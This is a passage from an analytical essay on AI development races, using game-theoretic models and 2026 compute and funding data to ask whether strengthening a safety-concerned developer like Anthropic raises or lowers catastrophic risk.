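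Under winner-only risk, how much a developer minds a disaster also affects how much it wants to win. If the safer developer has safety of 0.95 and its rival 0.70, winning instead of losing is worth 0.95 + 0.25d to the safer developer, because its victory prevents a more dangerous one. Winning is worth 0.70 − 0.25d to the rival. Greater concern therefore makes the safer developer race harder and the rival less eager to win, and at a d of 2.8 the rival would no longer want to win. People at a cautious developer might justify racing in much the same way, but the argument holds only if their system really is the safer one.

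#### A simpler race with the same result

An older model makes the effect easier to see. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes and extends a race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman devised in 2016. Each developer has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. The fastest developer wins, and only the winner's safety matters. A developer's enmity, e, is how bad it thinks losing to a rival is compared with a disaster, so a developer with an e of 0.4 thinks losing is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

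Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Its safety level follows in three steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ.
2. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s.
3. The follower accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

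In the 2016 model, all developers have the same enmity, e. If their enmities differ, the steps still work with e as the follower's enmity. Suppose the cautious developer has an enmity of 0.4 and the unconcerned one has 0.8.

| Who leads, and by how much | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Unconcerned developer, by 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Unconcerned developer, by 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Cautious developer, by 0.2 | 0.25 |
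| Cautious developer, by 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Cautious developer, by 0.8 | 1.00 |

A cautious leader has to hurry if its follower is reckless, while a reckless leader can take its time if its follower would rather lose than risk a disaster. Supporting a cautious developer that starts well behind makes the world less safe until it catches up. After that, the cautious developer needs a lead twice as large as the unconcerned developer's to reach the same level of safety.

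Both leaders in this model know how dangerous their systems are and want as much safety as competition allows. A real unconcerned leader might decide that most safety work is unnecessary even with no rival close behind. In that case, the difference in belief also matters, and it favours the cautious developer. People who call a developer safety-concerned usually mean both that it thinks the problem is harder and that it minds a disaster more, so the two effects oppose each other.

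### What the model leaves out

The developers in Jensen and colleagues' model value safety only because a disaster would harm them. Jensen and colleagues point out that a developer that cared only about safety "would not be subject to the same consideration". Under independent risks, such a developer would have no reason to spend anything on capability. It would use a subsidy to make its own system safer, and its rival would face no extra pressure. Under winner-only risk, it would still race if it believed its own system was safer than its rival's. Few people think any frontier company fits this description, since they all sell their models and need the revenue.

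The model has only one round of choices, so developers can't watch each other and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two identical firms adjust their speed continuously, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is beyond a steadily rising safety threshold. In one type of equilibrium, a leader that gets far enough ahead pauses, while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. The follower's rush adds no risk while it is behind, because the danger depends only on the leader. However, the firms can't cut back on their own safety work, so the paper doesn't cover the response that matters here. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states, a moderately hostile or weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile one that is close behind will gamble on it.

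Nobody in the model can join or leave the race, and Jensen and colleagues say it poorly handles cases where a developer would prefer to stop. A large subsidy might cause a rival to quit or discourage a new company from starting, and either would reduce independent risks. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which a laggard agrees to give up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Helping the leader could make such an offer more attractive, since the leader would have more to share.

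**The rule for winning.** A developer with twice its rival's capability has a two-thirds chance of winning, so a laggard always has some chance. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide the outcome. Emery-Xu's summary of the work adds that danger grows with the loser's influence on safety relative to the winner's. Helping a very cautious developer looks best under the assumption of winner-only risk, which gives the loser no influence on safety.

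The model assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winning system is or when it arrives. If developers valued having advanced AI sooner for its own sake, even a dominant one would use some of its compute for capability, and Jensen and colleagues accept that their claim about very large subsidies would no longer be strictly true. Sharing the prize, however, would raise safety. Bova and colleagues study a promise by all developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, everyone has an enmity of 0.8, and they pledge half the prize to causes that they consider 80 per cent as good as winning it themselves, the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45, almost as much as if its lead had doubled. Customers could also make the prize depend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition among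 businesses that use AI models generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. That model covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophes.

The model assumes that each developer's safety compute protects only its own system, whereas shared research would raise A for everyone. With two identical, correctly informed developers, winner-only risk, and θ and d set to zero, halving the price of compute for one of them raises the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 0.70 to 0.73. Doubling the productivity of both developers' safety work raises it to 0.80, even though each responds by spending about a quarter less on safety. A subsidy that pays for published methods could therefore do more good than one that only lowers the recipient's costs. But sharing also gives developers a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition*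 (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.

Finally, the subsidies come with no conditions. They also take nothing from the rival, so they are additions rather than transfers, in the terms used earlier. In his summary, Jensen is lukewarm about changing compute prices to improve safety. He thinks discounts would probably work much better if they went only to developers that pass a safety audit. The recipient then couldn't use the entire advantage to go faster, and even a developer unconcerned about safety would have a reason to take care.

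### Do rivals respond this way?

One newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), appears to predict the opposite. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, the paper finds that if one company can credibly commit to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too. A government project designed to put safety ahead of speed could likewise make private developers more careful.

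The two results are compatible because they concern different actions. In Jensen and colleagues' analysis, the cautious developer becomes stronger, which lowers its rival's chance of winning and gives the rival less to protect. A promise to go slowly raises the rival's chance of winning and gives it more to protect. A donor or customer who helps a cautious developer usually makes it stronger and only hopes that it will go slowly. Even if it does, the effect may be limited. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals slow only part of the way when one developer holds back, and that their response depends on how the prize is structured.

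Disagreement among developers about the risk also makes other policies harder. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short in this case. A tax makes a developer pay for the danger it creates, but a developer that sees little danger may respond too little or in the wrong way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of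 ending after each further round.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. Other things being equal, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher after a rival had chosen Unsafe than after a rival had chosen Safe. When both had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third.

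The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weak. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again. The evidence that players copy their rivals is stronger, but it too came from a search done after the planned tests had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the careful developer.

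If developers behaved like these players, falling behind a cautious developer would tempt a rival to cut corners, but seeing the leader play safe would encourage the rival to play safe too. The experiment supports the second effect better, but that effect works only if the cautious developer stays visibly careful while it is winning.

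## Does a stronger cautious developer slow the race or speed it up?

A developer chooses its speed as well as its safety budget. For example, it can move chips between serving customers and training the next model without changing its safety team. Speed matters separately because safety research takes time. If the most dangerous systems arrive two years later, researchers have two more years to prepare.

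A stronger cautious developer is most likely to slow the race if it gains a clear lead, or if a less careful rival drops out. If it only catches up with a less careful leader, the race probably speeds up.

### A lead as spare time

A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra testing and still finish first. Fudenberg and Koh's game of two identical firms can be used to calculate how much time a lead gives. In the game, safety knowledge advances at a steady fraction, g, of the fastest possible development speed, and danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose the leader is exactly level with safety knowledge, and the follower would need L months at full speed to reach the leader's present capability.

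- If the leader stops, the follower catches up after L months.
- If the leader continues at the safe speed, g, the gap shrinks by 1 − g each month, so the follower catches up after L/(1 − g) months.

With a six-month lead and a safe speed of half the maximum, the leader can develop safely for 12 months before a rival moving at maximum speed catches up. If the safe speed is three quarters of the maximum, the leader has 24 months.

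By the same arithmetic, a cautious developer in second place can reduce safety work by catching up. If it narrows a six-month gap to three months, it halves the time its rival could have spent on safety. The harm depends on how much of that time the rival would have used. Suppose an unconcerned leader would spend a quarter of any lead on safety, and a cautious leader three quarters.

| Cautious developer's position | Months the leader spends on safety |
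|---|---|
| 12 months behind | 3 |
| 4 months behind | 1 |
| Level | 0 |
| 4 months ahead | 3 |
| 12 months ahead | 9 |

If the cautious developer starts 12 months behind, its supporters must improve its position by 16 months to restore the original three months of safety work. If their support runs out halfway, the result is less safety work than before they started. If the unconcerned leader would have used none of its lead for safety, narrowing the gap does no harm, at least on this measure.

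Fudenberg and Koh also examine whether a leader would choose to use its lead this way. In one of their examples, the leader is level with safety knowledge and slightly ahead of its rival. If it expects the rival to slow down too after catching up, it slows down now. If it expects the rival to race whatever happens, it races, because slowing down would earn it about 1.5 per cent less than racing immediately. That loss is small enough that a leader slightly more concerned about disaster might accept it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society.

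A lead also has to come early to slow the race. Once capabilities are far beyond safety knowledge, the leader races even if it expects its rival to cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much profit. The leader controls the danger in this game, so a cautious developer can reduce it by slowing down only while it is in front.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as a call to slow capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies voiced support, and critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Gan cites the essay for the objection that a developer that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. If so, even a leading company may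 not feel that its lead gives it much time to spare.

### More racers, smaller leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model from the previous section, in which the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. It also covers races with more than two teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race, and when µ is small, a team can win by skipping precautions.

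With n teams, the average gap between the best and second-best is µ/(n + 1), where µ is the width of the range. The gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra competitors therefore leave the leader less spare time, even if they are no more reckless than the existing ones.

The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5, meaning each team considers losing to a rival half as bad as a disaster.

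| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill matters little (µ = 0.5)** | | | |
| Nothing, even about themselves | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only their own | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| **Skill matters a lot (µ = 4)** | | | |
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 12% | 17% | 27% |

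The figures are the chance of disaster. Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, which seems to imply that a cautious developer should keep its progress secret. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their game, hidden progress can make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The conclusions differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and changing speed. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption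 is closer to the situation of AI developers, who release new models every few months.

### What sets the pace among equals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can go faster only by being less safe. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates speed from safety. Every developer puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Slower developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they spend longer exposed to the dangers of that level.

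Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. One per cent a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. The "value of a month" is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A developer decides whether to accept the delay as follows:

1. It counts only its own share of the danger. With N equal developers, each bears one Nth of the harm that its speed adds.
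2. It loses something by waiting. Future income is worth less than present income (a discount rate, r, of 0.25 per cent a month), and rivals become more likely to win the prize of commercial leadership.
3. The loss of the prize is larger when a month's head start improves the odds more (κ, set at 0.075) and when the prize makes up more of what developers stand to earn (π, set at 0.5).
4. The developer therefore accepts the month only if its value is at least N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

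For three developers, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month. Under a rule that binds all three equally, there is no contest and all the danger is counted, so the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent, which has a large effect on speed.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of race in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
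| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These numbers illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research. Those rows are therefore assumptions, and only the others are results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, so the benefit would be much smaller. If safety knowledge didn't grow with time, delay would only prolong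 the danger, and developers wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

#### Extra compute may not change the pace

Gan doesn't give developers different amounts of compute, but the equations allow it, and extending the model this way gives a result close to the neutrality theorem. A developer's arrival date depends on its research share multiplied by its compute. If a developer that spends 50 per cent on research loses a quarter of its compute, it can raise the share to 67 per cent and arrive on the same date. It does so because its incentives haven't changed. It could offset a loss of up to 47 per cent before it had no more chips to move from serving customers to research. A cautious developer that gained compute would likewise keep its old pace and use all the extra chips to serve customers.

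This result is too strong to take literally. In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from serving customers, whereas real developers need that revenue to buy more chips. The model also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute developers devote to it rather than the amount. But a modest transfer away from an unconcerned developer could still leave its speed nearly unchanged if it cares enough about winning to put research ahead of customers.

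### When one developer holds back

Supporters usually hope that a strong cautious developer will use its position to slow down. Gan calculates what happens if one of three developers slows down and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three held back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
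| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if all three developers adopted it. A pledge by all three wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Rivals don't always slow down when one developer does. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, with two opposite effects:

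- A month's head start adds most to a developer's chance of winning when that chance is near one half. A rival whose chance rises from a third toward a half therefore gains more from hurrying.
- A rival that expects to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down.

For small changes among N equal developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the guaranteed value, and with five, more than 15 times. In Gan's three-developer example, the prize is exactly three times the guaranteed value, so rivals respond only to large changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing makes opponents more likely to race therefore holds in this model only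 when the prize is large enough, and one developer's restraint leads others to slow down most easily when there are few competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because the firms in their model can respond to each other over time. They find three ranges of danger. When danger is low, no equilibrium of the type they mainly study has both firms permanently keeping to the safe speed. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing unconditionally is not. The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits and β is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. The middle range is wider when a rival's progress lowers profits more quickly.

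In the middle range, a cautious developer might help by making its restraint visible and believable. A strong developer can do this better because its rival can see that it could have gone faster. But it also has to convince its rival that it will keep holding back after the rival catches up, and it can't prove that by having more compute.

### When one developer is more worried than the others

In Gan's model, all developers give catastrophe the same weight. The same formulas can roughly estimate what happens when one developer gives it three times as much weight as its two rivals. With all three level, the cautious developer would accept a month of delay if it removed 2.75 per cent of the hazard, while its rivals would require 8.25 per cent. As the cautious developer falls behind, its chance of winning drops, which gives it even less reason to hurry. It ends up putting about 1 per cent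 of its compute into capability research and arrives more than two years after its rivals. Its chance of winning falls from 33 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The rivals slow down a little, cutting their research share from 50 to about 40 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 60 per cent. Their response roughly matches Gan's figures for a restrained developer. The cautious developer's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the strategy of keeping it at the frontier, because it soon falls behind if it acts on its concern and can keep up only by racing much as its rivals do.

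Extra concern slows a developer only if its own speed adds to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision about when to move. Suppose exactly one developer will build a superintelligence, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever builds it. If a developer values the loss from a catastrophe at 100, its expected loss is 20 whether it or its rival goes first, so only the prize affects its choice. If it valued that loss at 1,000, its expected loss would be 200 either way, and it would race just as hard. This case is extreme because it assumes that someone will certainly build the system and that slowing down doesn't make it safer. But people who join a race because "someone else will build it anyway" reason this way, and greater fear won't slow them down.

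Whether concern about safety slows a developer thus depends mainly on what it expects to happen if it holds back. A cautious developer has reason to slow down if it believes the delay would be used well, but reason to keep up if it believes rivals would take its place.

### Can better safety research speed up the race?

In Gan's model, when a cautious developer shares its safety work, its rivals go faster, because each month of delay then removes less danger. With three racing developers, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed speed. But the developers respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. In Gan's examples of more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the improvement.

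Spending more on safety has a similar effect. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they would take chips from customers and put all the remaining compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set their speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves each free to choose its speed. Gan concludes from the model that the accord can lower the danger without slowing the race.

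Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that develop no faster than safety allows then give up less growth. This conflicts with Gan's result less than it seems to, because safety research has different effects in the two models. In Gan's model, it makes any given speed less dangerous, which weakens the reason to go slower. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the speed at which firms can develop with no danger at all. Even when safety progress is very fast in their model, racing can remain an equilibrium if each firm expects the other to race.

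Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment weakly supports the idea that people speed up when the danger falls. Players chose the faster, Unsafe option significantly more often when the maximum chance of a setback was 10 per cent than when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results. The finding suggests that developers might use some of the benefit of safety research to go faster, but gives little indication of how much.

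### Narrowing the gap, widening it and removing a racer

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the effect of strengthening a cautious developer depends heavily on its position in the race. Suppose three developers know each other's capabilities and each has an enmity of 0.8. The leader is 0.2 ahead of second place and 0.5 ahead of third, so its safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, out of a maximum of 1.

| Change | Leader's safety |
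|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Second place gains 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Third place gains 0.1 | 0.25 |
| The leader gains 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Second place drops out | 0.625 |
| Third place drops out | 0.25 |

Helping a cautious developer in third place does no harm until it overtakes the second-place developer. Helping a cautious developer in second place makes the leader rush, and the effect doubles if the added compute or market share is taken from the leader, because the leader loses what its rival gains. If the cautious developer is already the leader, the same help gives it more room to be careful.

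Fernández Domingos and Han found borderline evidence that falling behind tempts players to choose Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. Averaged over all combinations of previous choices, the odds of an Unsafe choice instead rose by about 11 per cent for each step a player was ahead, although this was only marginally significant. This may be because players who prefer the faster option tend to get ahead. Every player faced one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when a competitor joins or leaves.

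Permanently eliminating a leader's advantage could have a different effect from narrowing it. If every developer in Gan's model published its capability discoveries immediately, all would advance together and nobody could win the prize by hurrying, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors could also use what they publish. If only one cautious developer shared its discoveries, it would give up its lead and its rivals would still have a reason to race.

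#### Which developer leaves

In most of these models, removing one developer slows the others, but the effect depends on which one leaves. In the rough calculation with one cautious developer and two unconcerned ones, the chance of catastrophe was about 60 per cent. If each remaining developer adds as much danger at a given speed as before, closing the cautious developer lowers the chance to about 56 per cent, and closing one of the unconcerned developers lowers it to about 34 per cent. The second drop is larger because the remaining unconcerned developer has only a slow rival to beat and can win at a much lower speed.

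This comparison leaves out the shared safety work that would disappear with the cautious developer, which could easily be worth more than 4 percentage points, and where its compute and staff would go. In Gan's calculations, they leave the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more or fewer firms. They find that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so a merger slows the race even though all the compute stays in it.

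They also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI, and extra resources may make the outcome safer, according to UChicago Harris. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Extra resources may then make the outcome more dangerous.

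In a small industry, extra compute for developers could therefore bring AGI earlier and still make it safer, if they put enough of that compute into safety. In a crowded industry, it would make AGI arrive earlier and be more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is about resources for every firm, so it doesn't settle what happens when only a cautious firm receives them. But it gives a reason to prefer a shift that leaves fewer developers at the frontier over one that adds a cautious newcomer.

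## Do resources gained by one developer come from another?

The displacement rate is the amount rivals lose for each unit a cautious developer gains. The higher the rate, the more those gains are transfers from rivals rather than additions to the total. The rate has little effect on whether safety spending rises, but a large effect on whether capability spending falls.

### The displacement formula

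Call the displacement rate δ, and call the two developers' marginal safety shares m_C for the cautious one and m_U for the unconcerned one. Leave aside compute that serves customers, so that each developer puts whatever it doesn't spend on safety into capability. If the cautious developer gains one unit, the totals change by these amounts:

- **Safety spending:** m_C − δm_U
- **Capability spending:** (1 − m_C) − δ(1 − m_U)

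The two changes add up to 1 − δ, the amount by which the industry grows. The formula holds the shares fixed, so it leaves out the offsetting that the neutrality theorem relies on.

Suppose the cautious developer spends 10 per cent of an extra unit of resources on safety and the unconcerned one spends 2 per cent. These shares are invented for illustration.

| Displacement rate | Change in safety spending | Change in capability spending |
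|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.100 | +0.900 |
| 0.5 | +0.090 | +0.410 |
| 0.75 | +0.085 | +0.165 |
| 0.92 | +0.082 | −0.002 |
| 1 | +0.080 | −0.080 |

Safety spending rises in every row. Capability spending falls only if δ is above 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so nearly everything the cautious developer gains must come from its rivals' budgets. This threshold falls as the cautious developer's safety share rises, and would be 0.51 if it spent half of each extra unit on safety.

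Below the threshold, the industry gets more safety work and more capability. This is an improvement only if each added unit of safety work can offset the capability added with it, which is nine units when δ is 0, 4.6 when δ is 0.5, and 1.9 when δ is 0.75.

Some people guess the overall effect of a dollar without estimating the two shares. In an online forum discussion about rating AI companies, one commenter guessed, without a calculation, that if a dollar spent by an average company has an effect of −100 on the future, a dollar spent by Anthropic has an effect of −75. The commenter thought that Anthropic did harm by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. The commenter also gave a significant probability, though less than half, to Anthropic having the worst consequences of any company, because its attention to safety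 might reassure people and so prevent good regulation. Another participant also thought every company's effect was negative, but was unsure of their relative sizes by orders of magnitude.

If we guess that a dollar has an effect of −100 at other developers and −75 at Anthropic, a dollar gained by Anthropic has a net effect of −75 + 100δ. This is −75 for a pure addition (δ = 0) and +25 for a full transfer (δ = 1), with a break-even point at δ = 0.75. Someone can therefore think Anthropic is the best of the frontier companies and still oppose giving it money. The break-even point is the ratio of the two harms, so if Anthropic's figure were −90, δ would have to exceed 0.9 for the gain to help. If a dollar at Anthropic did good on balance, even a pure addition would help.

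Combined with the invented shares of 10 and 2 per cent, the guess implies that a dollar of safety work does about 1.9 times as much good as a dollar of capability work does harm. Someone who put that ratio at 4.6 would need a δ of only 0.5, so disagreements about δ are partly disagreements about how useful safety research is.

### What sets the displacement rate

#### Chips, power and prices

Factories and power stations take years to build, so an order for compute placed today mostly takes chips from other buyers. Suppose a cautious developer's order raises the price of compute by 10 per cent. Within a few months, suppliers respond by offering 2 per cent more compute, and other buyers cut their purchases by 8 per cent. Of every ten units the developer gets, two are new and eight come from other buyers. If suppliers eventually offer 24 per cent more at that price, and other buyers still cut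 their purchases by 8 per cent, three quarters of what the developer gets is new.

Only some of those other buyers are rival AI developers. If rivals account for half of what other buyers give up, δ is 0.4 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. The same contract can therefore be closer to a transfer between developers at first and later mostly add to developers' total resources.

According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, the neutrality theorem depends on contributors ignoring their own effect on prices, even if they have identical technology, preferences and endowments. With AI, neutrality could fail because some developers rent chips and others own them. A large developer that rents most of its chips can slightly lower the rental price by moving money from chips to safety research, which saves it money on all the chips it still rents. A developer that owns its chips doesn't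 save this way. Moving chips from one to the other therefore changes how much each gains by funding safety, even if both care about it equally.

Announced compute plans show no obvious displacement. Over eleven months, Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion and covering at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to a count by reporters at The Information cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. During 2026, OpenAI raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion. But δ compares what a rival has with what it would have had otherwise, and OpenAI might have planned to spend more if Anthropic had ordered less.

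The type of deal gives some indication of whether one developer's gain is another's loss. Anthropic's $50 billion agreement with Fluidstack to build data centres in Texas and New York mostly adds to the total supply of compute, though the buildings still need chips and power that others want. Anthropic has also committed at least $30 billion to rent servers from Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest backer, and some of those servers might otherwise have run OpenAI's models. Amazon supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The Shape of the Money* (Jordamøn, 2026), OpenAI has agreed to use at least two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's own chips.

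#### Investors

A developer that loses customers can still keep its budget if investors make up the difference. Suppose 90% of the revenue the cautious developer gains comes from its rivals. If investors replace one sixth of the rivals' loss, δ drops to 0.75, the break-even point under the forum guess. If they replace half, it drops to 0.45. Investors can also make the loss worse if they withdraw because customers are leaving.

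OpenAI's fundraising in 2026 fits both patterns. *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), a German article relaying Financial Times reporting, says that OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it wanted another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had reportedly raised $11 billion of that by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic then listed its shares and raised more than $100 billion, counting a private placement, and OpenAI struggled to complete its round. An investor in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

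These figures give a rough upper limit on the displacement so far. Even if OpenAI had raised none of the $30 billion, and Anthropic's listing were the only reason, OpenAI would have lost about 30 cents for each dollar Anthropic raised. The true figure is probably lower, because investors had other reasons to hesitate. *OpenAI-Aktie* mentions a worry about returns on AI spending that also affected Google, Meta and Nvidia. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at about $13.5 billion, against $567 million for Anthropic. The upper limit could rise, since OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027 and may get less for its shares then.

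#### Growth of the market

A developer can gain revenue in a fast-growing market without taking much from other suppliers, but in a flat market every dollar it gains is one that another supplier loses. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, tracks its customers' AI spending. Their spending on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for heavy use, rose 42 per cent in July 2026 but only 1.5 per cent over August and September combined, according to Freedom Bunker. Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that total AI spending rose 1.65 per cent in October. If the slowdown lasts, δ for revenue from businesses will be higher than in the spring.

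Price competition can push δ above 1. Suppose a cautious developer cuts its prices and still takes in $10 million more. Its rival loses $6 million from customers who leave and another $8 million from matching the lower prices for those who stay. The rival's total loss is $14 million, so δ is 1.4. With safety shares of 10 and 2 per cent, each dollar the cautious developer gains would lower total capability spending by 47 cents. Customers save the $4 million difference and may spend it on more AI.

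### Anthropic's use of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the compute at Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts. The data centre, in Tennessee, was built for xAI, the AI developer that Elon Musk founded and that his company SpaceX has since absorbed. The agreement looks like a direct transfer of compute from one frontier developer to another.

Other statements suggest a smaller transfer. Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (2026). SpaceX's stock market listing filing, quoted in Willison (2026), confirms that the next Grok model was in training at Colossus 2. If the chips at Colossus 1 would otherwise have been idle, SpaceX lost no useful compute, though another developer that would have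 rented them may have lost access. According to the filing, Anthropic also gets some capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX more plausibly gave up chips it could have used itself.

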